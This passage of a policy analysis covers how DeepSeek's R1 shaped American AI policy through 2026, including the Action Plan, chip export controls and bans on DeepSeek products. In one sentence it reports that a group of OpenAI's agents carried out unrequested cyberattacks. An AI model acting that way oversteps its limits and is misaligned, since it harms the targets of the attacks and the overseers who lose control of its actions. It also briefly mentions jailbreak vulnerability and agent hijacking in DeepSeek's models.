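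OpenAI had asked for something very similar in March, when Lehane suggested "reimagining" the institute as a single "front door" to the government that would also check foreign models for back doors and malign influence. In June, NIST (2025) described CAISI as industry's "primary point of contact" for testing. Commerce officials may have reached the same idea on their own, but a popular Chinese model gave them an obvious reason to add foreign models to CAISI's work. That addition is one of the likelier effects of R1 on American policy.

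### The Action Plan

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) on 23 July, one day after the deadline in Order 14179. It had already committed to writing a plan when share prices fell, so R1 could have influenced only the contents. The plan, whose introduction Sacks and two other officials signed, presents AI as a race for "global dominance" that the United States must win "just like we won the space race".

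The plan is not a law. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, notes that the plan applies mainly to the government rather than to private companies. The plan discusses China in several places, including passages on the growth of its electricity grid and its influence on international standards, but never mentions DeepSeek.

Much of the plan continues the turn that began in January. It asks agencies to:

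- find and repeal federal rules that "unnecessarily hinder" AI;
- limit AI-related funding to states whose AI laws might make the money less effective;
- review the Federal Trade Commission's past investigations and orders, and seek to change any that "unduly burden" AI innovation.

The funding proposal revived, in milder form, part of what the Senate had rejected three weeks earlier. The plan adds that Washington should not interfere with "prudent" state laws, but does not define "prudent."

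The administration was still willing to use government contracts to influence how companies build their models, though for political neutrality rather than safety. The plan proposed that the government buy language models only from companies whose systems are "free from top-down ideological bias". Trump put this into effect by executive order the same day, according to CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI*, a summary from a research centre at Georgetown University.

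#### Open models as an answer to China

The plan's support for open weights is probably the clearest sign of R1's influence. The plan argues that open models have "geostrategic value" because they could become the global standard in business and research, and that the United States therefore needs leading open models "founded on American values". To that end, it proposes giving start-ups and academics easier access to computing power and helping smaller businesses use open models.

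The Trump plan's support for open models went further than the Commerce Department's 2024 report under Biden, which Interconnects' *The White House's plan for open models* calls positive about open models but limited in its power to set an agenda. Semafor's *Trump's AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) found the new support unexpected, because some members of the administration worried that China benefits from knowledge the United States shares. R1 helps explain why they lost the argument. Once a Chinese company was giving away a strong model, keeping American models closed would not stop people from using open ones, and many would use Chinese models instead.

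The Action Plan responded to R1 by encouraging American companies to publish more models, though it leaves the decision to publish a model "fundamentally up to the developer". An official who saw R1 as a risk signal might have asked for tests before publication.

The plan told CAISI to check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points and censorship, an instruction that CSET also attributes to the popularity of those models. That instruction and the broader one to assess adversaries' models led to the DeepSeek tests that CAISI published in September. Neither instruction imposed requirements on American developers.

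#### Provisions that treat AI as dangerous

Other parts of the plan suggest that the administration cared about more than the race. The plan acknowledges that developers "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output". To address this, it proposes a research programme under DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), methods of controlling AI systems, and their resistance to attack. It also asks several agencies to improve the science of testing.

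The plan's section on national security warns that the most powerful systems may soon help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. It argues that, because the United States leads in AI, the risks in American models are "likely to be a preview" of what adversaries will have. This is close to Anthropic's view. The plan tells CAISI to test such models "in partnership with" their developers, which leaves the developers free to decline.

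The plan's strictest safety measure would require every institution with federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers. The plan would enforce this "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". If AI makes it easier to design a pathogen, the screening could stop someone from obtaining the material to make it. But the duty falls on laboratories and their suppliers, not on the companies that build the models.

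Anthropic's reaction shows that its case had partly succeeded. *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* welcomed the stronger safety testing and said that many of the recommendations reflected Anthropic's submission, but the company still wanted standards for what developers must disclose. The administration had accepted that advanced AI could be dangerous and was willing to pay for research and testing, but it would not require anything of developers. Officials still considered risk after the competition shock, but the shock affected who had to address it.

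### The December order against state laws

By the end of 2025, most of the safety requirements for American developers came from the states. In September, California enacted SB 53, a narrower successor to the bill its governor had vetoed. The law requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents.

On 11 December Trump signed an order aimed at such laws. The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opens by claiming that leadership in AI will promote American security and "dominance across many domains", and describes Biden's policy as an "attempt to paralyze this industry". The order refers to a race with adversaries but mentions neither China nor DeepSeek, as the administration no longer needed to cite a particular Chinese model to make the argument.

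The order directed the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list those it considered onerous. States on the list could lose some federal broadband money, a penalty Cruz had also tried to introduce in June. Trump also asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would override state AI laws.

He needed that law because a president cannot repeal a state's statutes by executive order. OpenAI had acknowledged in a footnote in March that overriding state laws would take an act of Congress. The December order has a negative sign because it was meant to weaken duties on American developers, but it did not remove any by itself. SB 53 took effect three weeks later, on 1 January 2026.

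## Chip export controls after R1

The Trump administration consistently opposed new obligations for American developers, but it changed course several times on China's access to chips. Between April 2025 and November 2026 it restricted one chip and then allowed it again, abandoned a worldwide licensing scheme, approved sales of a much stronger chip, and made it harder for Chinese companies to rent American chips abroad. Supporters and opponents of the controls both wanted to keep the United States ahead, and both cited R1.

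### What the limits measured

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which issues export licences, set its first limits on AI chips in October 2022. A chip needed a licence for China only if it reached two limits at once. One was a score of 4,800 for total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed by the precision of its arithmetic:

$$\text{TPP} = \text{trillions of operations per second} \times \text{bits per number}$$

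Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. The other limit was 600 gigabytes per second for data exchange with other chips. Developers train large models on hundreds or thousands of chips that constantly share results, so slow links waste computing time.

Nvidia needed to get under only one of these limits. According to the technology site Fudzilla, Nvidia cut the link speed of its A100 from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the result in China as the A800. It then roughly halved the H100's link speed to make the H800, which calculates as fast as the H100. The Wire China reported that the Commerce Department recognised its mistake within a month of the 2022 rule but didn't correct it until October 2023. By then, the H800 had been on the market for nearly seven months, according to the Institute for Progress, a Washington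 think tank.

The 2023 rule dropped the test of link speed. As CSET explains, it added performance density, which is a chip's TPP divided by its area in square millimetres and serves as a rough measure of how advanced the chip is. A data-centre chip now needed a full licence, which officials would usually refuse for China, if it had either:

- a TPP of 4,800 or more; or
- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density of 5.92 or more.

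Somewhat weaker chips needed a quicker form of licence. The lower limits for this band were a TPP of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or a TPP of 1,600 with a density of 3.2. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, has a TPP of about 2,370 and a density of about 2.9, so it fell just below the first TPP limit and the second density limit. SemiAnalysis described Nvidia as "perfectly straddling the line".

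| Nvidia chip | TPP (approximate) | Status for China |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 5,000 | Restricted since October 2022 |
| A800 | 5,000 | Legal until October 2023 |
| H100 | 15,800 | Restricted since its release |
| H800 | 15,800 | Legal until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,370 | Legal until April 2025; sales allowed again from July 2025 |
| H200 | 15,800 | Case-by-case licences since January 2026 |

The H20 is slow at training but good at running finished models, because that work depends more on how quickly a chip can fetch data from memory. Training a reasoning model involves both kinds of work. To train R1, DeepSeek had the model write sixteen answers to each question for comparison, and the H20 is well suited to writing answers. In a guest article for ChinaTalk, the policy researchers Heim and Huang listed reinforcement learning among the uses for which the H20 remained valuable. A limit based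 on calculating speed therefore left out memory speed, which also mattered for models like R1.

### The chips DeepSeek had

DeepSeek reported training V3 on 2,048 H800s and R1 on 512. Its parent fund had bought its A100s before the first export controls. Both purchases were legal if the H800s arrived before October 2023, as most analysts assume they did.

The evidence about the rest of DeepSeek's stock is weaker. SemiAnalysis estimated that the company and its parent had about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, a generation that includes the H100, H800 and H20. Heim and Huang described the same number as a cluster of H800s. Amodei first told interviewers they were all H100s and later corrected himself. The mix matters because DeepSeek could own H100s in China only if someone had smuggled them. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei wrote that some of the chips had probably been smuggled, but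 he also noted Nvidia's statement that DeepSeek's advances were "fully export control compliant".

DeepSeek could also legally rent chips from foreign cloud companies, so it did not need to break the law to train R1. The model showed the downside of leaving the H800 on sale but provided little evidence about whether the 2023 limits worked.

### The case against the controls

Within ten days of R1's release, Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding up China's progress. Chinese engineers had to find better methods because they couldn't buy as many chips as they liked, while American companies could and so had little reason to use them efficiently. Once China learned to make its own advanced chips, it would have both the hardware and the better methods.

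Brookings also pointed to the black market in chips and to the ease of using chips in another country over the internet. It concluded that the United States should "outrun the competition" through investment and light regulation instead of tripping up its rivals. On this view, R1 was a reason to relax both chip export controls and rules on AI developers.

Chip scarcity probably influenced what DeepSeek worked on. Sheehan and Winter-Levy supported the controls in *Chips, China, and a Lot of Money* (2025), but Sheehan thought they were a likely cause of the company's efficiency. Amodei disagreed, arguing that DeepSeek was not much shorter of chips than American companies and simply had very talented engineers. Even if scarcity helped, it doesn't follow that DeepSeek would have done worse with more chips. The Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export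 Controls* (2025) argued that nobody thinks Meta or OpenAI would benefit from losing 90% of their computing power.

### The case for tighter controls

In his essay, published the week after share prices fell, Amodei argued that R1 made the controls "even more existentially important". If engineers find a method that gets four times as much from each chip, companies use the saving to train better models rather than buy fewer chips. Each chip is then worth more, so denying it to a rival matters more. The Foundation for American Innovation compared this to Henry Ford finding a way to drive ten times as far on the same petrol, which would make oil reserves more valuable.

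The reasoning is easier to follow with numbers. If a country has *C* chips and better methods multiply the output of each by *m*, its effective computing power is

$$E = m \times C$$

Suppose one country has 100,000 chips and another has 10,000. If both adopt a fourfold improvement in efficiency, they can do what used to take 400,000 and 40,000 chips. The first country still has ten times as much computing power, and it can now build models that neither could build before. Heim and Huang call this the "performance effect". The second country can now build models that used to need 40,000 chips, which they call the "access effect".

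The ten-to-one ratio may be what counts in a contest between countries, but the absolute level matters more for misuse. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon once it reaches an effective power of 30,000, both countries can now build it. Heim and Huang accepted this and argued that governments should pair the controls with institutions that identify AI risks and build defences against them. Amodei's essay was almost entirely about the ratio. He expected AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" to need millions of chips and to arrive in 2026 or 2027. He argued that if China could not get those chips, the United States and its allies might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one.

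Supporters of the controls also argued that it was too early to judge them. Heim and Huang dated the first effective restrictions to October 2023, and Chinese companies were still using data centres they had filled with chips before then. The companies would notice the shortage when they needed to replace those chips or expand. It would affect service to customers as well as training, because AI companies typically use 60% to 80% of their computing power to run models.

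The third argument relied on DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes him as saying in an interview, "Money has never been the problem for us ..." This is good evidence, since a Chinese executive who says that the controls hurt gives Washington a reason to keep them. Supporters gave too much weight to another of his remarks, that Chinese companies needed up to four times as much computing power for the same results. CSIS attributes this to the weaker H800. But in the passage that Heim and Huang quote, Liang attributes half of the disadvantage to less efficient use of data, a weakness in method that better chips would not fix.

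Amodei already supported stricter export controls before R1. Two weeks before its release, he and Matt Pottinger, a former White House official, called for them in The Wall Street Journal's *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (2025). Amodei's company also competes with DeepSeek, but neither this nor his earlier support makes his argument wrong.

### What later evidence shows

The delay that Heim and Huang described seems to have been real. In testimony to the Senate Banking Committee in June 2026, Feith (2026) said that Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as China's best, and that Chinese chips were falling further behind, partly because of the controls. Feith favours strict controls, but the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, has published a similar judgement about models. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026)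 quoted the telecoms analyst Xiang Ligang as saying that the gap between the best American and Chinese models "could persist for quite some time". In April 2026, CAISI put DeepSeek's V4 eight months behind the American frontier, whereas R1 had come out about four months after o1. The two figures measure different things, but they do not support the idea that scarcity was helping China to catch up.

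The controls have been less successful at limiting the spread of Chinese models. Taboga found that the leading American laboratories' closed models lost well over half their share of OpenRouter traffic in the eighteen months after R1's release. A chip shortage limits how many customers DeepSeek can serve directly, but people elsewhere can run its open weights on American chips.

China has also made progress with its own hardware. Tao reports that DeepSeek's V4 Pro can run on several of Huawei's Ascend systems. He adds that a halt in Nvidia's shipments had led some Chinese companies to rethink how they run their models, and cites an industry analyst, Ma Jihua, who thought a long halt could speed up the move to domestic chips. This gives some support to part of the Brookings argument, but the Chinese government wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, and nobody can observe how fast that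 industry would have grown without the controls.

R1 did not prove the controls futile, although some claimed it did. Sheehan and Winter-Levy's more modest conclusion, from 28 January 2025, has held up better. They thought R1 had discredited the hope of stopping China from training any highly capable model, but not the aim of slowing the spread of powerful AI through China's economy and armed forces. It is still uncertain how much strict controls can achieve, because the United States has hardly tried them. Chinese companies could buy H20s for most of 2025, apply for H200s in 2026 and rent better chips abroad until November 2026.

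### OpenAI's complaint about distillation

Chip controls also do not address distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. In late January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on outputs from OpenAI's models. OpenAI's terms of service forbid using those outputs to develop competing products. Sacks repeated the charge on television. Amodei took no position on it in his essay.

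V3's training text contained answers from OpenAI's models, but DeepSeek could have collected them unintentionally from web pages, so they don't prove deliberate copying. Distillation from OpenAI's models is a poor explanation for R1's improvement over V3. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning, so DeepSeek could not have copied it through an ordinary account, and R1-Zero improved greatly without imitating worked solutions.

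If the charge is true, it weakens the case that chips alone decide the race. A company that trains on a stronger model's answers, a practice called distillation, avoids some of the computation that model needed, and it can get the answers with a paid account. By late 2026, analysts were treating limits on distillation as a complement to chip controls. Tao reports that CNBC expected the two together to widen the American lead through 2027.

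OpenAI complained that a competitor had taken something valuable, and the obvious remedy is to detect and block customers who do this. The complaint gave officials no reason to ask how safe OpenAI's models were. It was also awkward because, six weeks later, OpenAI asked the government to let it train on copyrighted works without permission.

### The decisions from 2025 to 2026

| Date | Decision | Chinese access to American chips |
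|---|---|---|
| 15 January 2025 | Biden administration publishes the AI diffusion rule | Tighter, once in force |
| April 2025 | Licence requirement for the H20 | Tighter |
| May 2025 | Commerce Department declines to enforce the diffusion rule | Looser than planned |
| July 2025 | Government lets Nvidia resume H20 sales | Looser |
| December 2025 | Trump approves H200 sales | Looser |
| 15 January 2026 | Rule on H200 licences takes effect | Looser |
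| 19 November 2026 | Rule on remote access takes effect | Tighter |

#### The diffusion rule and the H20

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) appeared five days before R1. It would have required licences for advanced chips across most of the world, with different terms for different groups of countries, partly to stop buyers from passing the chips on to China. It also controlled exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models, but not open weights like R1's.

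Winter-Levy predicted on 28 January that industry would use R1 to argue against the rule. The Commerce Department dropped it in May, before companies had to comply. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, attributes the decision to protests from industry and American allies. Anthropic had asked the government to keep and strengthen the rule. R1 may have helped the rule's opponents, but they had objected to it from the start.

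The H20 decisions followed R1 more closely. Amodei, Heim and Huang, and the Foundation for American Innovation all called for restrictions on the chip in January, and the administration imposed a licence requirement in April. Three months later it let Nvidia sell the chip again. CNAS (2025), another Washington think tank, criticised the reversal and warned that the government was already enforcing its chip rules too slowly.

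#### The H200

Trump's approval of the H200 was a much larger concession. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that the chip has more than six times the processing power of the H20. Trump refused to allow the B30A, a China-specific version of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chip.

Under the rule in the Federal Register (2026), officials decide each licence application case by case instead of presuming they will refuse it. The rule covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000, more than four times the 2022 limit. Exporters must certify that American customers will not face delays and that sales of the chip to China will stay below half of its sales in the United States. Chinese buyers must screen remote users of the chips.

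An independent American laboratory must also test samples from each shipment to check that the chips are no faster than the exporter claims. The rule does not require any test of the models that buyers train on the chips, and American law did not require American developers to have their models tested either.

In January 2025, Winter-Levy doubted that the administration would respond to a Chinese breakthrough by letting China buy more advanced American chips, but it did so within eleven months.

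#### Remote access

CSET pointed out in 2023 that Chinese companies could still rent restricted chips in foreign data centres. Ten days after R1's release, the Foundation for American Innovation asked Congress to end this practice, and the House passed a bill to do so in January 2026. In November, the administration introduced a rule that requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo.

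Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as a combined TPP of 12 million, or about 760 H100s. The 512 H800s DeepSeek used for R1 total 8.1 million, and the 2,048 it used for V3 total 32.4 million. Without a licence, a Chinese company could therefore still rent enough chips to repeat R1's last training stage, but not enough to train V3 as quickly as DeepSeek did. Operators cannot avoid the limit by splitting the work between linked data centres.

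*US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that the rule also requires exporters to get licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. American companies are exempt if exporters file monthly reports. The rule formally repeals the diffusion rule, eighteen months after the government gave up on enforcing it.

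The rule's immediate cause was a scandal at Nvidia, whose head, Jensen Huang, had resigned the week before after admitting an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspected of supplying Nvidia chips to China. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the rule the first policy response to the scandal. The idea predated the scandal, though. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* suggested that publishing the rule could help the department answer its critics. The department's announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), unusually attributed the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council.

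The scandal weakens Amodei's argument from January 2025 that smugglers could hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion. The Information has since reported that Jensen Huang's ties to the Megaspeed executive enabled more than $7 billion of chip sales to China. If that figure is right, the trade came close to the scale that Amodei thought would be difficult to hide.

### Why the same aim led to opposite policies

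U.S. officials restricted chip sales to China and later allowed them for the same purpose, to maintain a U.S. lead. The 2023 rule restricted chips of the H200's class to preserve America's military lead. The 2026 rule on the H200 describes sales to China as "necessary to ensure the national security benefits of U.S. leadership" in AI.

Jensen Huang and others in the industry argued that strict controls would push China to become self-reliant, whereas sales would keep it dependent on American technology. That argument holds only if American chips would replace Chinese ones. The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China*, written while Trump was considering the H200, argued that they would not, because Huawei could not make enough chips to meet Chinese demand and imports would therefore add to China's total supply. It also argued that Beijing would reserve part of the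 market for its own manufacturers, whatever Washington did.

The Institute for Progress estimated that without exports or smuggling, the United States would hold 21 to 49 times as much of the AI computing power produced in 2026 as China. Unlimited H200 sales would reduce that advantage to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. The estimates vary with Chinese demand and the number format used to measure the chips' speed. The January rule capped sales, so the lower figures are for a looser policy than the one Trump adopted.

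Both opponents and supporters of chip export controls could cite R1. Opponents could argue that the controls were useless because DeepSeek had succeeded despite them, while supporters could argue for stricter controls because DeepSeek had succeeded by using the H800. Officials who saw R1 as a competition shock shared an aim but could still disagree about the means. None of their export decisions has a sign in the sense used here, because neither limiting nor licensing sales to China adds to the safety duties of OpenAI or Google.

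Support for chip controls could easily go with opposition to safety rules. For example, the Foundation for American Innovation called for stricter controls, but argued in the same article that R1 had probably doomed any safety regime that required models to be licensed, because good open models would spread anyway. It wanted governments to concentrate on defence instead.

### Rhodium's scenarios for the compute gap

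*Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 paper from the research firm Rhodium Group, compares the two approaches. It measures the compute gap as the computing power installed in the United States divided by all the computing power available to Chinese companies, including what they rent abroad.

In its first scenario, Trump makes a deal that lets Chinese companies rent American chips through large American cloud companies. In its second, the government enforces the rules on smuggling and remote access strictly and withdraws the H200 licences. The gap peaks at 7 times in 2027 under the deal, and reaches 12 times that year under strict enforcement. By 2030 the result also depends on how fast China expands its own chip production:

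| American policy | Gap in 2030 if Chinese production grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Deal on rented chips | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict enforcement gives the United States a larger lead in either column. But the comparison assumes that American policy does not affect Chinese production. If Jensen Huang is right that controls speed it up, the choice may be between a deal with slow Chinese growth and strict enforcement with fast growth. The gap in 2030 is fivefold in both cases, so the controls would have enlarged the American lead for only a few years.

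Rhodium thinks a "muddled path" between the two scenarios is more likely than either, with fear of Chinese retaliation and the changing influence of Trump's advisers keeping him from committing to one. Events in late November fitted that description. On 23 November the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List, the register of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. Shipments of Nvidia's Hopper chips to China had stopped, according to Tao, but the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett made further tightening depend on proof that the most advanced chips had reached China.

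### Slowing down at home while holding China back

A newer argument for controls is based on the danger of AI itself. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed that AI companies deliberately slow the growth of their models' abilities. He was worried that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a group of OpenAI's agents had carried out unrequested cyberattacks. His plan begins with independent evaluators inside each company, followed by limits agreed among democratic countries and then coordination with China. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that Amodei also asked Washington to stop sales of powerful chips to China and to act against smuggling and remote access.

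Rhodium summarises the logic: the United States can afford to slow its own development only if China slows down too. A simple model makes the trade-off clearer. Let *L* be the American lead in months, *u* the American pace and *c* the Chinese pace, where 1 is the present speed of progress. If China is moving faster, its developers catch up after

$$T = \frac{L}{c - u}$$

CAISI puts the American lead over China at eight months. If American companies halved their pace and China continued at full speed, that lead would last 16 months. It would last 32 months if chip controls cut China's pace to three-quarters, and China would never catch up if they cut it to half. On these assumptions, controls give companies more time to work on safety. Amodei outlined the idea to ChinaTalk in February 2025, and in 2026 he tied it to a proposal for an actual slowdown.

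The model leaves out how Chinese developers learn from American ones. DeepSeek followed o1 within months, and if Chinese companies do distil American models, slower American progress would give them less to copy. China would then slow somewhat even without any controls, so the United States could slow down at less risk than the argument assumes.

The controls also make it harder to get China's cooperation, which the plan needs for its last step. China's commerce ministry called Amodei's essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang objected that Amodei wanted to cooperate with China while openly trying to widen the American lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still proposed to work with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". He ruled out a complete pause, arguing that authoritarian states must not build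 powerful AI first.

Amodei treats AI as both a risk signal and a competition shock, and his proposal is the only one in the chip debate that would also bind American developers. His second essay asks for a law that requires testing and limits the pace of AI development. The November rule adopted some of the chip controls he wanted, but the Bureau of Industry and Security justified it as a way to stop companies from evading existing controls and did not mention slowing American development. A longer lead makes American AI safer only if companies use some of the extra time to make it safer, and in early December 2026 no federal law required them to.

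## American bans on DeepSeek's products

Chip controls limit what DeepSeek can buy from American companies. Federal agencies, states and Congress also tried to restrict Americans' use of its products. Most of these measures apply only to government employees and contractors, and most of the harms their sponsors named depend on the company being Chinese.

### The first blocks

The US Navy warned its personnel on 24 January 2025 not to use DeepSeek, at work or privately, because of security and ethical concerns about the model's origin and use. Technology shares fell three days later, so the fall cannot have prompted the warning. Over the following week the Pentagon began blocking DeepSeek's service on its network, and NASA told its staff to keep DeepSeek off agency devices.

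Texas banned DeepSeek from state devices on 31 January, and New York and Virginia followed in February. Legislators in Georgia and Kansas introduced bills that would also cover other Chinese models, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025).

Virginia's governor gave the broadest reasons for a ban. Digital Policy Alert's *Governor signed Executive Order 46 banning the use of DeepSeek AI* lists possible Chinese government access to data, unencrypted transmission, vulnerability to jailbreaking and a failure to block harmful prompts. The last two concern the model's safeguards and would be just as worrying in an American model. But the governor's remedy was to ban one company's product, so a state employee could switch to another chatbot without anyone checking how it handled the same prompts.

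### Bills in Congress

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the most drastic bill on 29 January. Senator Hawley's office's *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China* describes DeepSeek as a "data-harvesting, low-cost AI model" that had sent technology shares plummeting. The bill would prohibit:

- importing AI technology from China or exporting it there;
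- AI research by American companies in China or with Chinese companies;
- American investment in Chinese AI development.

According to *Hawley's AI Bill Proposes Jail for Downloading Chinese AI Models*, anyone who knowingly downloaded a model such as R1 could face up to 20 years in prison, a fine of $1 million, or both. That reading treats a download as an import. If putting weights online also counted as an export, Meta would have had to stop publishing its Llama models, because people in China can download them. The bill could therefore have severely restricted American developers, but its purpose was to keep technology from China, and it included no test of whether a model was dangerous.

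Gupta and Reddie (2025) argued in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation* that the bill would hurt American technical dominance. Much like the two sides in the debate over chips, they and Hawley shared an aim but disagreed about the method. The Senate sent the bill to its Judiciary Committee the day Hawley introduced it, and WTFVote's page on the bill, *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025*, lists no action since.

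The No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act was much narrower. Its House sponsors, Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Darin LaHood, said the Chinese government could use the app for surveillance and misinformation, as ABC News' *House lawmakers push to ban AI app DeepSeek from US government devices* reported. Researchers had just found hidden code that could send users' login details to China Mobile, a state-owned company barred from operating in the United States, though the code did not show that any details had been sent. Gottheimer called this "a five-alarm national security fire", according to Northeastern University's *Lawmakers Push to Ban DeepSeek on Government Devices, Mirroring TikTok Concerns*.

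The No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act would give the White House budget office 60 days to write standards for removing DeepSeek's app, with exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research. PolicySoup's page on the bill shows it still in committee. Senators introduced a similar bill, but Congress restricted DeepSeek through other legislation.

In April 2025 the House select committee on China published *DeepSeek Unmasked*, a report accusing DeepSeek of sending Americans' data to China, shaping answers to suit the Communist Party, copying American models through distillation and using restricted Nvidia chips. None of the main charges was that third parties could misuse R1. The committee recommended tighter export controls and action on the risks of Chinese models.

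### The defence law

Congress first restricted DeepSeek by statute in the annual defence act, which became law on 18 December 2025, according to Crowell & Moring's *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2025). Under section 1532, reproduced in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, the Secretary of Defense had 30 days to order the removal of DeepSeek's AI from the department's systems and devices. The section also bars contractors from using it in their work for the department.

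The section also covers AI from DeepSeek's owner, High-Flyer, and from any entity that High-Flyer owns, funds or supports, or in which it holds at least a 20% stake. The secretary can waive the ban case by case for:

- scientific research;
- evaluation and testing for national security;
- counterterrorism, counterintelligence and other military operations;
- functions critical to the department's mission.

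The section's only automatic ban is on DeepSeek and High-Flyer. For other AI companies based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, it only requires the secretary to "consider" guidance, and contractors have to avoid their products only if he issues it. Some summaries make the section sound broader, such as Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security*, which describes a general prohibition on AI from companies based in those four countries.

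Section 6604 gave the Director of National Intelligence 60 days to write standards for removing "the DeepSeek application or any successor application or service" from the intelligence agencies' national security systems (AGORA, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604*).

The same law includes safety provisions that apply to American models too. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes a required Pentagon policy on jailbreaks and tampering with training data, and a common framework for testing models. Congress could evidently write rules about a model's behaviour regardless of its origin. But they apply to the Pentagon as a customer, so they place no new duty on developers that don't sell to it.

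### The Entity List

Adding DeepSeek to the Entity List would restrict American sales to the company but would not stop anyone in the United States from using its models. A committee of officials from several departments approved DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies for the list in 2025, but by June 2026 the Commerce Department had not published the additions. Aaj TV's *US delays blacklisting DeepSeek, over 100 Chinese firms* (2026), a Reuters report, attributes the delay to fear of escalating tensions with Beijing.

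Part of the case against DeepSeek came from a senior State Department official whom Reuters did not name. The official said the company had supported China's military and intelligence operations and had tried to get restricted chips through shell companies in Southeast Asia. The official offered no public evidence for these allegations, and nobody can check them by testing the model.

Stan (2026) notes in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that a listing normally follows the committee's approval. Kevin Kurland, a former Commerce official, told Reuters that "trade policy is overshadowing the use of a critical national security tool". The administration would have had little reason to wait if it had thought only about holding back a rival. It was also trying to keep relations with China stable, and for at least several months that mattered more.

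### The Homeland Security order

Civilian agencies decided for themselves whether to block DeepSeek until Markwayne Mullin, the Secretary of Homeland Security, issued a general order, which became public on 19 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) gives the order's original release date as 24 July, though Johnson's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (2026) dates Mullin's letter to 26 June.

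Mullin used a 2018 law on federal supply chain security, under which a council of officials reviews a supplier and recommends whether to exclude it. The Department of Homeland Security then decides for civilian agencies, while the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence decide for their own parts of government, as Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) explains.

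The order told agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and to remove any they had. Agencies had 60 days to ask for an exception. Counted from 24 July, that period ended on 22 September, four weeks before the Federal Register published the order. The order does not cover national security systems. It also does not affect private computers or personal use, according to *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026).

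Mullin's main concern was data. He wrote that DeepSeek's servers are in China, where the law gives the intelligence services wide access to companies' infrastructure, and that employees' prompts "could produce actionable intelligence on U.S. persons and/or government programs". He also warned that the models themselves might contain malware, but he cited a study of DeepSeek's iPhone app, and flaws in an app are not evidence about the model's weights.

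CAISI, another part of the same government, had better evidence. It had tested the model's weights directly and found that its safeguards were weak and that attackers could easily hijack its agents. The Stochastic Parrot's *DeepSeek Order* (2026), an AI-written analysis of the order and its footnotes, found no reference to either of CAISI's evaluations of DeepSeek.

The order also covers third-party products "developed using DeepSeek implementations", without defining the phrase. A BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *US Bans DeepSeek From Government Use* (2026) says this could mean products that send requests to DeepSeek's models, or any app whose programmers used DeepSeek to write some of the code. Products that send requests create a continuing risk to data, but an app partly written with DeepSeek may create none once the code is finished, and an agency would find it very hard to detect.

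### The stated grounds

The table sorts the reasons officials and legislators gave. The last column covers a hypothetical case in which an American company releases a model with the same abilities and faults as R1.

| Ground | Who cited it | Would it apply to the American model? |
|---|---|---|
| Data reaching China | Virginia, Hawley, sponsors of the House bill, House committee, Homeland Security | No, if the company kept the data out of China |
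| Censorship and propaganda | Sponsors of the House bill, House committee | No, unless it shared the Communist Party slant |
| Links to China's military or intelligence services | State Department official | No |
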